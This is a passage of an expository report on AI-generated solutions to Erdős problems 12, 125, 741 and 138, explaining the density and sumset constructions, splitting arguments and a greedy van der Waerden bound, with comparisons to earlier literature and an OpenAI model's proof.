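After the team shared the solutions publicly, someone observed that a minor adjustment to Erdős and Sárközy's 1970 construction would have answered the questions. Tsoukalas and colleagues report this without naming the person or describing the adjustment, but a smaller modulus could do it. The 1970 blocks, like the new ones, are narrow, running from $y_i$ to $\tfrac32y_i$, and consist of every number with a prescribed remainder, but their modulus is larger than necessary. Erdős and Sárközy needed a factorial because they made later members leave remainder 1 on division by *every* earlier member. It is enough to give all the members of a block one common prime factor and control the remainder for that prime. In the example above, this means a modulus of 15 for the second block. With the factorial, the modulus would have to be a multiple of every number up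 to at least 33, and so larger than $10^{14}$.

Elsholtz and Planitzer had even used a reserved prime for each layer of their set, for much the same purpose. But their layers consisted of squares, so the set could have at most $\sqrt N$ members up to $N$. The same limit applied to any attempt to improve the 1970 example with squares of primes. It did not apply to the 1970 block construction, which Erdős and Sárközy describe on the same page, a few lines before the squares of primes.

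The agent did not settle the third question in Problem 12, which is whether the reciprocals of the members of a set with property P always have a finite sum. Erdős and Sárközy thought that they probably do, and even that one constant bounds the sum for all such sets. In the May 2026 preprint, Tsoukalas and colleagues described the question as still open and seemingly difficult.

A set can be denser than $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and still have reciprocals with a finite sum, as a set with about $N/(\log N)^2$ members up to $N$ does. The set with blocks at $2^{i^3}$ is far from a counterexample, because its reciprocals add up to less than 0.01. The reciprocals of all the numbers from $P$ to $1.1P$ add up to about 0.095, and block $i$ contains only one in $V_i of those numbers, so the blocks contribute about 0.095 divided by 15, then by 105, then by 1,155, and so on. Moving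 the blocks closer together would not help, since the sum depends on the moduli $V_i$ and hardly at all on where the blocks start. A set with an infinite sum would need a way to keep its blocks apart without thinning each new block by another prime factor.

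## How common are sums of numbers written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and base 4?

For problem 12 the agent could design its own set. Problem 125 is about one particular set, which Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked about in 1996. Let $A$ contain the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let $B$ contain the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. In other words, members of $A$ are sums of distinct powers of 3 and members of $B$ are sums of distinct powers of 4. The two sets begin like this:

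- $A$: 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, 28, 30, 31, 36, 37, 39, 40, 81, ...
- $B$: 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, 65, 68, 69, 80, 81, 84, 85, 256, ...

The sumset $A+B$ contains every number from 0 to 243 except 62, 63, 143, 144 and the numbers from 207 to 242, according to Hasler and Melfi (2024), in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*. The question is whether $A+B$ has positive lower density, meaning that it contains at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to $N$ for every large $N$. AlphaProof Nexus proved that it does not.

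### More pairs than integers

The problem would be trivial with two copies of $A$. Adding two numbers with digits 0 and 1 in base 3 gives digits 0, 1 and 2 without carrying, so $A+A$ contains every natural number. The first interesting case comes from changing one of the two bases from 3 to 4.

The set $A$ is the base-3 pattern that the agent used for 12(i). Up to $N$, $A$ has about $N^{0.63}$ members and $B$ has about $N^{0.5}$, so they form about $N^{1.13}$ pairs, which is more than the number of integers available. Up to a million, $A$ has 8,192 members and $B$ has 1,024, which gives 8.4 million pairs. All their sums lie below 1.15 million, so an integer in that range has about seven pairs on average. This average grows without limit as $N$ increases. If the sums were spread out at random, $A+B$ would contain almost every integer. Erdős conjectured that the density of $A+B$ is positive.

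Burr and his co-authors also asked whether the sums of distinct powers of several bases always have positive density when there are more combinations than integers. The bases 3, 9 and 81 are a counterexample. Their exponents add up to 1.10, but every power of 9 or 81 is also a power of 3, so the three sets have gaps in the same places. Below 81, the largest members are 40 (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), 10 (1 + 9) and 1, which add up to 51, so no sum falls between 52 and 80. In base 81, the sums use only 42 of the 81 possible digits, the same 42 in every position. Their share of the numbers below $81^n$ is therefore $(42/81)^n$, which tends to 0.

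In response to a counterexample, Melfi's *On certain positive integer sequences* restricted the general conjecture to bases that are pairwise coprime, as 3 and 4 are. No power of 3 above 1 equals a power of 4, but close pairs such as 243 and 256 turn out to be enough.

Before 2026 the known bounds did not settle the question. Melfi proved in 2001 that $A+B$ has at least a constant times $x^{0.965}$ members up to $x$, and Hasler and Melfi raised the exponent to 0.97777. Ignoring the constant, this guarantees about 0.6% of the integers up to $x=10^{100}$, and the guaranteed share shrinks toward zero as $x$ grows. Hasler and Melfi also proved that the lower density is at most $1015/1458\approx0.696$. In January 2026, a copy of the catalogue's entry on the website *Open-access mathematical research insights* still listed these as the best bounds.

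### Cutting both numbers at a digit

The agent's proof compares $D(N)$, the share of the numbers from 0 to $N-1$ that lie in $A+B$, at a starting scale $N_0$ and at a much larger scale. It uses two powers $3^k<4^m$ that are close together.

Cut a member $a$ of $A$ before its last $k$ digits in base 3, and a member $b$ of $B$ before its last $m$ digits in base 4:

$$a=3^k a_{\text{top}}+a_{\text{bot}},\qquad b=4^m b_{\text{top}}+b_{\text{bot}}.$$

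All four pieces have only the digits 0 and 1, so the top pieces also belong to $A$ and $B$. The largest possible $a_{\text{bot}}$ is $k$ ones in base 3, which equals $(3^k-1)/2$, and the largest possible $b_{\text{bot}}$ is $m$ ones in base 4, which equals $(4^m-1)/3$.

Now let $M=3^k$ and collect the multiples of $M$ in the sum:

$$a+b=M\,(a_{\text{top}}+b_{\text{top}})+\underbrace{(4^m-3^k)\,b_{\text{top}}+a_{\text{bot}}+b_{\text{bot}}}_{c}.$$

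Call the number in the first bracket $y$. It is itself a member of $A+B$. If $a+b$ is below $MN_0$, then $y$ is below $N_0$, and so is $b_{\text{top}}$. The remainder $c$ is therefore at most

$$C=(4^m-3^k)N_0+\frac{3^k-1}2+\frac{4^m-1}3.$$

Since $y$ and $c$ together determine the sum, there are at most as many sums below $MN_0$ as there are pairs $(y,c)$. The number of choices for $y$ is $D(N_0)N_0$, and $c$ has at most $C+1$ values. Dividing by $MN_0$ gives

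$$D(MN_0)\ \le\ D(N_0)\cdot\frac{C+1}{M}.$$

If $4^m=(1+\delta)3^k$, the last factor works out as

$$\frac{C+1}{M}=\frac12+\frac13+\delta\Bigl(N_0+\frac13\Bigr)+\frac1{6M}.$$

For a fixed $N_0$, closer and larger powers bring this down toward 5/6. (When the power of 4 is the smaller of the two, $M=4^m$ and the calculation is nearly the same.)

The number line can be divided into cells of length $M$, numbered from 0. If the two powers were equal, a sum could lie in cell $y$ only if $y$ was in $A+B$. The bottom pieces would add up to at most $M/2 + M/3 = 5M/6$, so the last sixth of the cell would be empty. $A+B$ would therefore repeat its own pattern on a larger scale, with each member replaced by a cell that is at most five sixths full.

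### What happens with 243 and 256

Let $k=5$ and $m=4$, so that $M=243$ and the two powers differ by 13. The bottom pieces are at most 121 and 85, so the sums in cell 0 are at most 206. The next sum is 243, which explains the gap from 207 to 242.

For example, 279 is in $A$ and 261 is in $B$. Cutting them gives 279 = 243 + 36 and 261 = 256 + 5, so both top pieces are 1. The sum 279 + 261 = 540 is 2 × 243 + 54, and the remainder 54 is 13 + 36 + 5, where the 13 is 256 − 243.

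That mismatch causes a problem in cell 1, which runs from 243 to 485. There, $y=1$ can arise in two ways. Either $a$ contributes 243 and the sums run from 243 to 449, or $b$ contributes 256 and they run from 256 to 462. Each run alone has four holes, copies of the ones at 62, 63, 143 and 144, but the runs are offset by 13, so they fill each other's holes and together cover every number from 243 to 462. This leaves only 23 empty places in cell 1, compared with 40 in cell 0.

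The offset grows with $b_{\text{top}}$. Once $b$ contains $4^5=1024$, $b_{\text{top}}$ is at least 4 and the offset is at least 52, which is more than the 36 empty places at the end of the first cell. The largest sums then fall in the next cell. The factor in the formula is $(13N_0+207)/243$, which is below 1 only for $N_0=1$ and $N_0=2$. For a larger starting scale, the gap between 243 and 256 is too wide for the argument to prove anything.

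In general $\delta N_0$ has to stay below about 1/6. The table shows some closer pairs and how far each one works.

| Powers | Relative difference | Largest $N_0$ with a factor below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $3^5$ and $4^4$ | 5.3% | 2 |
| $3^{53}$ and $4^{42}$ | 0.21% | 79 |
| $3^{665}$ and $4^{527}$ | 0.0044% | about 3,800 |
| $3^{31867}$ and $4^{25254}$ | 0.00073% | about 22,900 |

### Repeating the step

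Dirichlet's approximation theorem guarantees that a close enough pair exists for every $N_0$. Let $\theta=\log4/\log3\approx1.26186$, so that $4^m=3^{m\theta}$. The powers $4^m$ and $3^k$ are close when $m\theta$ is close to the whole number $k$. For a large whole number $Q$, the fractional parts of $0,\theta,2\theta,\dots,Q\theta$ give $Q+1$ points between 0 and 1. If we divide that interval into $Q$ equal pieces, two of the points must fall in the same piece. The corresponding multiples of $\theta$ differ by another multiple, $m\theta$, which lies within $1/Q$ of a whole number $k$. The ratio of $4^m$ to $3^k$ then differs from 1 by at most about $1.1/Q$, so taking $Q$ much larger than $N_0$ is enough.

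The ratio is never exactly 1, since powers of 3 are odd and powers of 4 above 1 are even. Each pair's ratio therefore differs from 1 by a fixed amount, and getting closer to 1 requires larger powers. Larger powers also make the term $1/(6M)$ negligible.

At the starting scale $N_0=243$, the share is 203/243, or 83.5%. The third pair in the table gives a factor of 0.844, so at the new scale, $243\cdot4^{527}$, or about $5\times10^{319}$, the share is at most 70.5%. Repeating the step from there requires two powers that agree to about one part in $10^{321}$, and their exponents may have over 300 digits. Two steps beyond the 70.5% bound bring it below one half. Further steps bring it as close to 0 as desired at ever larger scales, so the lower density is 0.

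The written proof uses a factor of 0.99 at each step instead of one near 5/6, which takes less work and gives the same conclusion. The sequence of scales is also unnecessary. Let $L$ be the lower density. The step gives $L\le\frac56D(N_0)$ for every starting scale. Some starting scales have $D(N_0)$ arbitrarily close to $L$, so $L\le\frac56L$, which is possible only if $L=0$.

### The same step in 2024

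The bound of 1015/1458 that Hasler and Melfi proved is equal to

$$\frac56\cdot\frac{203}{243}.$$

One thinning step from $N_0=243$ gives this result in the limit of ever closer powers. The method in the proof is the same or nearly the same. The proof uses infinitely many pairs in which $4^\ell$ is slightly larger than $3^m$ and counts the sums below $3^{m+5}$, which is 243 times $3^m$. The 203 is the number of available cells, and the 5/6 is the largest fraction of each cell that can be filled.

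Most of their paper is about the opposite problem, showing that $A+B$ is large. For that, they followed the losses through runs of 16 or 18 consecutive powers of 3 and 4, averaged over all possible ratios between neighbouring powers, and concluded that longer runs would take too much computing time. The upper bound was a by-product of the same calculation, with a fixed window of 243 cells. They didn't replace 243 with a later scale, at which the share was already lower. Letting the window grow makes the proof a page long and removes the computation.

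The number 5/6 was connected with the problem even earlier, through the neighbouring entry in the catalogue, problem 124, which is about when sums of this kind include every large integer. According to its text, as copied by *Open-access mathematical research insights*, Carl Pomerance observed that the sum of $1/(d-1)$ over the bases $d$ must be at least 1 for this to happen. Burr and his co-authors recorded this without details in the same 1996 paper. For bases 3 and 4 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, so $A+B$ must miss infinitely many integers. The thinning argument uses the fact that 5/6 is less than 1 to prove a much stronger result.

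The argument also works for other bases, whenever the sum of $1/(d-1)$ over the bases $d$ is below 1. A version of Dirichlet's theorem for several numbers at once then gives powers of all the bases that are close together, and the cells again fall short by a fixed proportion. For example, it works for bases 3 and 5, since 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. So the general conjecture is false even for coprime bases, at least for lower density. The case Hasler and Melfi studied is a counterexample to the coprime version, which they asked about at the end of their paper.

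Tsoukalas and colleagues use problem 125 to illustrate how the full agent works. In the run they show, AlphaProof proved all but one of the goals in a draft. The language model split the remaining goal into three simpler lemmas, which AlphaProof then proved. Problem 125 was one of two problems on which the full agent was clearly cheaper than the basic one.

### Lower, natural and upper density

The agent's first proof, written before the catalogue's wording changed, was about natural density, which is slightly easier. If the share tended to a limit $d$, then $D(N_0)$ and $D(MN_0)$ would both be close to $d$ for large $N_0$, and a single thinning step would give $d\le\frac56d$. So the natural density cannot be positive. This alone does not rule out a share that oscillates forever between, say, 20% and 60%, but the agent's later proof, for lower density, does.

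Erdős's own version left out the powers $3^0$ and $4^0$. Its sums are a subset of $A+B$, so their lower density is also 0.

In their general question, Burr and his co-authors asked about positive density and positive upper density separately. For bases 3 and 4, the agent has answered only the first part. A participant in the catalogue's discussion pointed out that either the upper density is also 0, in which case $A+B$ has natural density 0, or it is positive, in which case $A+B$ has no natural density.

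Thinning cannot decide between them because it only bounds the share at the special scales $MN_0$. Between those scales, the powers of 3 and 4 move out of alignment and the share can rise again. For example, it rises from 83.5% for the numbers below 243 to 91.4% for the numbers below 463, because so much of cell 1 is filled. A proof that the upper density is 0 would have to show that these increases eventually become negligible. The lower bound of $x^{0.97777}$ is compatible with both outcomes, since it allows the share to shrink, though no faster than about $x^{-0.022}$. Nobody appears to have published a proof either way since the agent's result.

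## What happens to the sums of a set when the set is split in two?

Problem 741 is about dividing a set $A$ into two parts, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and keeping only the sums of two numbers from the same part. When the natural numbers are split into evens and odds, only the odd sums disappear, because two even numbers have an even sum and so do two odd numbers. Each part still produces every second number.

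Other splits leave very few numbers that are sums of two members of the same part. The basis of order 2 from the start of this report consists of the numbers with only 0s and 1s in base 4, together with those with only 0s and 2s. Every natural number is a sum of two members of this basis. Let $A_1$ contain the numbers with only 0s and 1s, and let $A_2$ contain the rest of the basis. Every sum within $A_1$ has only the digits 0, 1 and 2 in base 4, and every sum within $A_2$ is twice a number of that kind. Of the 1,048,576 numbers below $4^{10}$, fewer than 60,000 are sums within $A_1$ and fewer than 40,000 are sums within $A_2$. Both proportions tend to 0 as the exponent 10 is replaced by larger values.

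Burr and Erdős asked whether one can always avoid this by choosing a better split. Erdős (1994), in *Some problems in number theory, combinatorics and combinatorial geometry*, published two versions of the question. With the catalogue's later change of wording, they are:

- (i) If $A+A$ has positive upper density, can one always split $A$ into $A_1$ and $A_2$ so that $A_1+A_1$ and $A_2+A_2$ both have positive upper density?
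- (ii) Is there a basis $A$ of order 2 such that, for every split, $A_1+A_1$ and $A_2+A_2$ cannot both have bounded gaps?

A set has *bounded gaps* if there is a fixed length $L$ such that any $L$ consecutive numbers include a member of the set. The even numbers have bounded gaps, with $L=2$, but the squares do not. A set with bounded gaps has lower density at least $1/L$, but a set can have density 1 with unbounded gaps. One example is the set left after removing 2, then 4 and 5, then 8, 9 and 10, and so on from the natural numbers, with $k$ numbers removed starting at $2^k$. The removed numbers have density 0, but they leave gaps of every length.

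AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer to both questions is yes. A split that preserves positive upper density always exists, but for some bases no split preserves bounded gaps in both parts.

### From "density" to "upper density"

In January 2026, question (i) in the catalogue still referred to "positive density", according to a copy of its entry, *Problem #741*. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the wording changed after the agent disproved the literal, natural-density version and Thomas Bloom observed that Erdős probably meant positive upper density. The new version's assumption allows sets whose sumset has no natural density, and its conclusion requires less of the two parts.

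### Splitting into alternating blocks

For (i), the agent cuts the number line at points $M_0<M_1<M_2<\cdots$ that grow very fast. $A_1$ gets the members of $A$ from $M_0$ to $M_1$, $A_2$ gets those from $M_1$ to $M_2$, and so on, alternating. This split does not use the arithmetic of the set. If each block is much larger than everything before it, then at the end of each block nearly all of $A$ so far lies in the part that received that block. Upper density only requires a large share infinitely often, so both parts can meet the requirement at the ends of their own blocks.

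The easy case is when $A$ itself has positive upper density. Then, for some $c>0$, $A$ has at least $cN$ members up to $N$ for infinitely many $N$. The agent chose the cutting points $M_k$ from these $N$, far enough apart that $A$ has at most $\frac c4M_{k+1}$ members up to $M_k$. The block from $M_k$ to $M_{k+1}$ therefore contains at least $\frac{3c}4M_{k+1}$ members, all in the same part. Since each part gets infinitely many such blocks, each has positive upper density. So do their sumsets, because adding one fixed member of $A_1$ to every member of $A_1$ gives a shifted copy of $A_1$ inside $A_1+A_1$, and the same works for $A_2$.

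The harder case is when $A$ has density 0 but $A+A$ does not, as with the base-4 basis. Counting members is now useless, and the agent had to count sums. Suppose every member of $A_2$ up to $N$ is at most $K$. A sum up to $N$ that uses a member of $A_2$ then has one term between 0 and $K$, which leaves at most $K+1$ choices for that term. The other term is a member of $A$ up to $N$. Hence

$$|(A+A)\cap[1,N]|\ \le\ |(A_1+A_1)\cap[1,N]|+(K+1)\,|A\cap[1,N]|.$$

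The last term counts the sums that the split may have destroyed. For a fixed $K$ it becomes negligible compared with $N$ as $N$ grows, because $A$ has density 0. So the agent could choose each cutting point after the previous one, far enough away that the last term is at most $\frac c4N$, where $c$ is now a share that $A+A$ reaches infinitely often. At the end of each $A_1$ block, $A_1+A_1$ then contains at least $\frac{3c}4N$ numbers up to $N$. The same bound with the parts exchanged works at the end of each $A_2$ block. (In the easy case the bound would be worthless, since $K+1$ times a positive share of $N$ soon exceeds $N$.)

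The base-4 basis shows how quickly this works. Let the first three cutting points be $4^2=16$, $4^8=65{,}536$ and $4^{20}$, which is about $1.1\times10^{12}$. The basis has 8 members from 0 to 16 and 511 members from 1 to 65,536, so at most 8 × 511 = 4,088 numbers up to 65,536 are sums that use a member up to 16. The other numbers, more than 93% of the total, are sums of two members between 17 and 65,536. Those members are all in $A_1$. Up to the third cutting point, more than 99.9% of the numbers are sums of two members of $A_2$.

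### Tossing a coin for each member

Question (i) also has a proof that doesn't use blocks. We toss a fair coin for each member of $A$ and put that member in $A_1$ for heads and in $A_2$ for tails. If $n=a+b$ with $a\ne b$, then $a$ and $b$ are both in $A_1$ with probability 1/4. If $n=a+a$, then $a$ is in $A_1$ with probability 1/2. Any other ways to write $n$ can only raise the probability that it is in $A_1+A_1$. So every number in $A+A$ has at least a 1/4 chance of being in $A_1+A_1$.

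Let $d$ be the upper density of $A+A$. For infinitely many $N$, the share of numbers up to $N$ that lie in $A+A$ is close to $d$, and the expected share for $A_1+A_1$ is then at least about $d/4$. Since a share never exceeds 1, Fatou's lemma implies that the expected upper density of $A_1+A_1$ is at least $d/4$. The upper density of $A_1+A_1$ is therefore positive with nonzero probability.

The probability is in fact 1, by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. The law says that if changing finitely many of the tosses never affects whether an event happens, the event has probability 0 or 1. Suppose adding finitely many numbers to $A_1$ makes the upper density of its sumset positive. Apart from finitely many, the new sums form shifted copies of $A_1$, so either $A_1+A_1$ already had positive upper density or $A_1$ did. If $A_1$ did, then so did $A_1+A_1$, by the argument about shifted copies in the easy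 case. It follows that removing finitely many numbers from $A_1$ can't reduce a positive upper density of the sumset to 0. So the upper density of $A_1+A_1$ is positive with probability 1, and by symmetry so is that of $A_2+A_2$.

Almost every split therefore answers Burr and Erdős's question, at least in its amended form. This makes (i) look like one of the easier of the nine problems, although nobody seems to have written down either proof before 2026.

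A version with lower density would be harder, because both sumsets would need to contain a good share of the numbers up to every large $N$. Alternating blocks can't achieve that. In the base-4 example, $A_1$ has no members between 65,536 and $4^{20}$, so no sum within $A_1$ exceeds 131,072 until the next $A_1$ block starts. By $4^{20}$ its sumset contains at most one number in eight million. Coin tosses keep the *expected* share above a fixed level, but this does not rule out a much smaller actual share at infinitely many scales. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the documentation page for the Lean statements, lists the lower-density version without crediting a proof. It doesn't credit one for the upper-density version either, so the missing credit is poor evidence that the lower-density question is open.

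### A basis with one survivor in each zone

Erdős believed he could construct a basis of the kind described in (ii), but according to a remark quoted in the catalogue, he "could never quite finish the proof". The agent constructed such a basis, and its construction fits on half a page.

If two natural numbers add up to $m$, the larger one is at least $m/2$. So if every number in $[m/2, m]$ except $x$ is removed from the set, any sum equal to $m$ must use $x$. If $x$ then lies in $A_1$, the number $m$ cannot be in $A_2+A_2$.

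The agent did this at the scales $P_k=100^k$. It started with the natural numbers and, for each $k$, removed every number from $5.5P_k$ to $11P_k+k$ except $10P_k$.

| $k$ | Zone | Survivor | Sums that need the survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 to 1,101 | 1,000 | 1,100 and 1,101 |
| 2 | 55,000 to 110,002 | 100,000 | 110,000 to 110,002 |
| 3 | 5,500,000 to 11,000,003 | 10,000,000 | 11,000,000 to 11,000,003 |

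The set begins with all the numbers up to 549, then 1,000, then all the numbers from 1,102 to 54,999, then 100,000, and so on.

This is still a basis of order 2. In the zone from 550 to 1,101, every number up to 1,098 is a sum of two equal or consecutive numbers between 275 and 549, all of which are members (777 = 388 + 389, for example). Halving fails from 1,099 on because 550 is missing, but the survivor, 1,000, can be used for the remaining numbers, since 1,099 = 1,000 + 99, 1,100 = 1,000 + 100 and 1,101 = 1,000 + 101. The same two methods work in every later zone. Apart from the survivor, the numbers they use lie well above the end of the previous zone, at about $0.11P_k$, and below the start of the current one, at $5.5P_k$.

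A number outside the zones is a member, so it can be written as itself plus 0. The Lean statement explicitly allows this, since it requires only that $A$ together with 0 be a basis. Every number from 2 on is also a sum of two positive members (for example, 1,102 = 1,000 + 102), so the set doesn't depend on including 0.

However the set is split in two, one part lacks 1,000. That part cannot produce 1,100 or 1,101 as a sum, because the larger term would have to lie between 550 and 1,101, and 1,000 is the only member of the set in that range. In general, the part without $10P_k$ misses all $k+1$ numbers from $11P_k$ to $11P_k+k$. The numbers $10P_k$ may be divided between the two parts, but at least one part lacks infinitely many of them. The sumset of that part has gaps of at least $k+1$ for infinitely many $k$, so its gaps are unbounded.

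Suppose this basis is split into its even and odd members. All the survivors are even, so the even part still produces every even number. The odd part produces nearly every even number, but its sums jump from 549 + 549 = 1,098 to 1 + 1,103 = 1,104, and the corresponding jumps in later zones keep getting longer. Both sumsets have natural density 1/2, because too few sums are missing near $11\cdot100^k$ to change the density. The split therefore works for question (i), but those few missing sums are enough to make it fail for question (ii).

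The preprint's link for the formal proof of (ii) leads to the file for problem 12(ii) instead. The right file should be `erdos_741.parts.ii.lean`, because Google DeepMind's page names the theorem `erdos_741.parts.ii` and the other files in the team's collection of proofs are named after their theorems. For part (i), according to the preprint, the file `erdos_741.parts.i.lean` contains the proof for upper density, but the documentation page uses `erdos_741.parts.i` for the literal version that the agent disproved.

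### OpenAI's basis

A second AI system, an internal OpenAI model, solved (ii) with a different basis. The proof is one of three by the model in *Short proofs in combinatorics and number theory* (Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues, 2026). The human authors say their role was to digest the proofs and improve the write-up. The paper dates from the end of March 2026, almost two months before DeepMind's preprint, although DeepMind's run used the collection of problems as it stood in early February.

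OpenAI's basis is built from powers of 5. It starts with 2 and 3. Then, for each $Q=1,5,25,125,\dots$, it adds

- the single number $4Q$,
- the numbers from $5Q$ to $6Q-1$,
- the numbers from $10Q-1$ to $15Q$.

The first members are 2, 3, 4, 5, then 9 to 15, 20, 25 to 29, 49 to 75, and 100. For $Q=5$, the single number is 20. Together with the numbers from 10 to 15, which are already in the set, the new members produce every sum from 20 to 150:

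| Members added together | Sums |
|---|---|
| 10–15 and 10–15 | 20–30 |
| 10–15 and 20 | 30–35 |
| 10–15 and 25–29 | 35–44 |
| 20 and 25–29 | 45–49 |
| 25–29 and 25–29 | 50–58 |
| 10–15 and 49–75 | 59–90 |
| 25–29 and 49–75 | 74–104 |
| 49–75 and 49–75 | 98–150 |

For $Q=25$, the corresponding ranges cover 100 to 750, and so on, so every number from 4 on is a sum of two members.

Every sum from 45 to 49 uses the number 20. Without 20, the largest sum below this range is 15 + 29 = 44, and the next is 25 + 25 = 50. When the set is split in two, the part without 20 therefore has no sums from 45 to 49. Likewise, the part without 100 has none from 225 to 249, and the part without 500 has none from 1,125 to 1,249. As in the agent's proof, one of the two parts must lack infinitely many of the numbers 20, 100, 500 and so on.

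Both constructions make a whole run of sums depend on one number. Alexeev and colleagues note that theirs strongly resembles one that Erdős and Melvyn Nathanson published in 1975, in a paper on bases for the natural numbers. Erdős had therefore worked with a very similar construction almost twenty years before he described this proof as unfinished. Alexeev and colleagues also tried GPT 5.4 Pro, a publicly available OpenAI model, on all three problems. It reproved one of the other two results and the main bound of the third, but it didn't solve this one. They made fewer than ten attempts per problem, which is too few to say much about the difficulty, and DeepMind's agent solved (ii) at low cost.

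### Longer gaps and the original wording of (i)

OpenAI's gaps are much longer than the agent's. The run of missing sums from $9Q$ to $10Q-1$ takes up a tenth of all the numbers up to its end, whereas the agent's basis is only certain to lose about $k$ sums near $11\cdot100^k$. That is enough for question (ii), which only requires gaps that grow without limit. The agent could also have had long gaps if its zones ran from $5.5P_k$ to $15P_k$. Every sum from $11P_k$ to $15P_k$ would then have to use the survivor $10P_k$, and the set would still be a basis, because the other term would lie between $P_k$ and $5P_k$. With $k=1$, the part without 1,000 would miss 401 consecutive sums, from 1,100 to 1,500.

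Gaps of this size also disprove the literal version of question (i). In any split of OpenAI's basis, whose sumset has natural density 1, one part lacks infinitely many of the numbers $4Q$. If that part's sumset had a natural density $d$, then for large $Q$ it would contain about $9dQ$ numbers below $9Q$ and about $10dQ$ below $10Q$. But for infinitely many $Q$ it contains nothing from $9Q$ to $10Q-1$, so the two counts are equal, which is possible only if $d=0$. Therefore, no split of this basis gives both parts a sumset with positive natural density.

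The agent's basis for (ii) would not have been enough for this, since its even and odd parts both have sumsets of density 1/2. The argument with OpenAI's basis also doesn't affect the amended question, because a sumset can miss a tenth of the numbers at infinitely many scales and still have positive upper density, or even positive lower density, as long as it contains enough numbers elsewhere.

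## Does the gap between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit?

Problem 138 also divides numbers into two classes, but it concerns the arithmetic progressions inside each class instead of the sums. If the numbers from 1 to 8 are coloured red or blue in the order RRBBRRBB, no three equally spaced numbers have the same colour. This colouring can't be extended to 9, because a red 9 would complete the red progression 1, 5, 9 and a blue 9 would complete the blue progression 7, 8, 9. Every other colouring of the numbers from 1 to 9 also contains three equally spaced numbers of the same colour.

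Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927 that for every length $k$, once $N$ is large enough, every colouring of 1 to $N$ in two colours contains a one-coloured $k$-AP. The smallest such $N$ is the *van der Waerden number* $W(k)$, so $W(3)=9$. AlphaProof Nexus solved the variant about the gap $W(k+1)-W(k)$, proving in only a few lines that the gap tends to infinity.

### Four known values

The only known values of $W(k)$ are 1, 3, 9, 35, 178 and 1,132, for $k=1$ to 6. Kouril and Paul published $W(6)$ in 2008, according to MathWorld's *van der Waerden Number*. A table of exact values in *Exact Values and Bounds for Four Color Quadratic Polynomial van der Waerden* (November 2026) still has no entry for $k=7$.

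For general $k$, the upper and lower bounds are absurdly far apart. Van der Waerden's own proof gave an upper bound that grows like the Ackermann function, faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. Timothy Gowers reduced it in 2001 to

$$W(k)\le2^{2^{2^{2^{2^{k+9}}}}}.$$

For $k=3$, the top two steps of this tower give $2^{4096}$, a number with 1,234 digits, and three more exponentiations follow. Ronald Graham offered $1,000 for a proof that $W(k)<2^{k^2}$, according to a page from Simon Fraser University.

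The lower bounds are exponential. Erdős and Richard Rado proved the first one in 1952, and in 1968 Elwyn Berlekamp proved that $W(p+1)>p2^p$ for every prime $p$. For other lengths, the best bound was a constant times $2^k$ until August 2026, when Campos, Fox and Schildkraut (2026), in *A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers*, extended Berlekamp's result to all $k$ in the form

$$W(k)\ge(1-o(1))\,k2^{k-1},$$

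where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as $k$ grows.

### The least that Erdős asked for

The main question of problem 138 is whether $W(k)^{1/k}$ tends to infinity, that is, whether $W(k)$ eventually outgrows every exponential function $c^k$. Erdős offered $100 for an answer in *On the combinatorial problems which I would most like to see solved* (1981), and $500 elsewhere. *Three-color van der Waerden numbers grow super-exponentially* (Fox and Hunter, 2026) recounts that he guessed the answer is yes but expected a proof to be very difficult.

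In the 1981 paper, Erdős also asked whether the ratio $W(k+1)/W(k)$ tends to infinity. If it does, the answer to the main question is yes. He then asked whether one can "at least prove" that the difference $W(k+1)-W(k)$ tends to infinity.

Exponential lower bounds show that some gaps are huge, but they don't settle even this last question. If $W(k)$ is at least $c2^k$, then the gaps up to that point add up to at least about $c2^k$, so one of them must be at least about $c2^k/k$. But $W$ could still increase a lot at some lengths and barely increase at others. For the difference to tend to infinity, *every* gap from some point on must exceed any fixed number we choose.

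### Adding k numbers to a colouring

The agent's proof starts with a colouring of the numbers from 1 to $W(k)-1$ that has no one-coloured $k$-AP, which exists by the definition of $W(k)$. It then adds the next $k$ numbers one at a time. The extended colouring can contain one-coloured $k$-APs but must avoid one-coloured $(k+1)$-APs. Each new number becomes red if that completes no red $(k+1)$-AP, and blue otherwise. Mathematicians call such a rule *greedy* because it takes the first colour that works and never revises an earlier choice.

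The rule can fail only at a new number $x$ for which neither colour works. In that case there are $k$ red numbers and $k$ blue numbers,

$$x-d,\ x-2d,\ \dots,\ x-kd\qquad\text{and}\qquad x-e,\ x-2e,\ \dots,\ x-ke,$$

which $x$ would extend to progressions of length $k+1$. The original colouring had no one-coloured $k$-AP, so each of these two progressions contains at least one new number. Its largest member must therefore be new, which means that $x-d$ and $x-e$ are both at least $W(k)$. Since $x$ is at most $W(k)+k-1$, the steps $d$ and $e$ are at most $k-1$.

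Now consider the number $x-de$. Going back from $x$ in steps of $d$ reaches it after $e$ steps. Because $e$ is less than $k$, it is one of the red numbers. Going back in steps of $e$ reaches it after $d$ steps, so it is also one of the blue numbers. No number has both colours, so the rule never fails during the first $k$ additions. The result is a colouring of the numbers from 1 to $W(k)+k-1$ without a one-coloured $(k+1)$-AP, and hence

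$$W(k+1)\ge W(k)+k.$$

For $k=3$, take RRBBRRBB again. The rule makes 9, 10 and 11 red, which gives RRBBRRBBRRR. This contains red 3-APs, such as (1, 5, 9) and (9, 10, 11), but no one-coloured 4-AP. So $W(4)$ is at least 12, though its true value is 35.

If we continue with the same rule, the argument stops working at 16. The numbers 12, 13 and 14 become blue and 15 becomes red, but 16 can have neither colour, because a red 16 would complete the red progression 1, 6, 11, 16 and a blue 16 would complete the blue progression 4, 8, 12, 16. The progressions have steps of 5 and 4, so going back from 16, they would next meet 20 places earlier, before the colouring begins.

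The agent's proof still works if one more number is added. At the $(k+1)$th addition, $d$ and $e$ are at most $k$, and $k$ steps back from $x$ is still inside both progressions, so the gap is at least $k+1$. This bound is exact for $k=1$, since $W(2)-W(1)=2$.

### How weak the bound is

The guaranteed gap is tiny next to the gaps between the known values:

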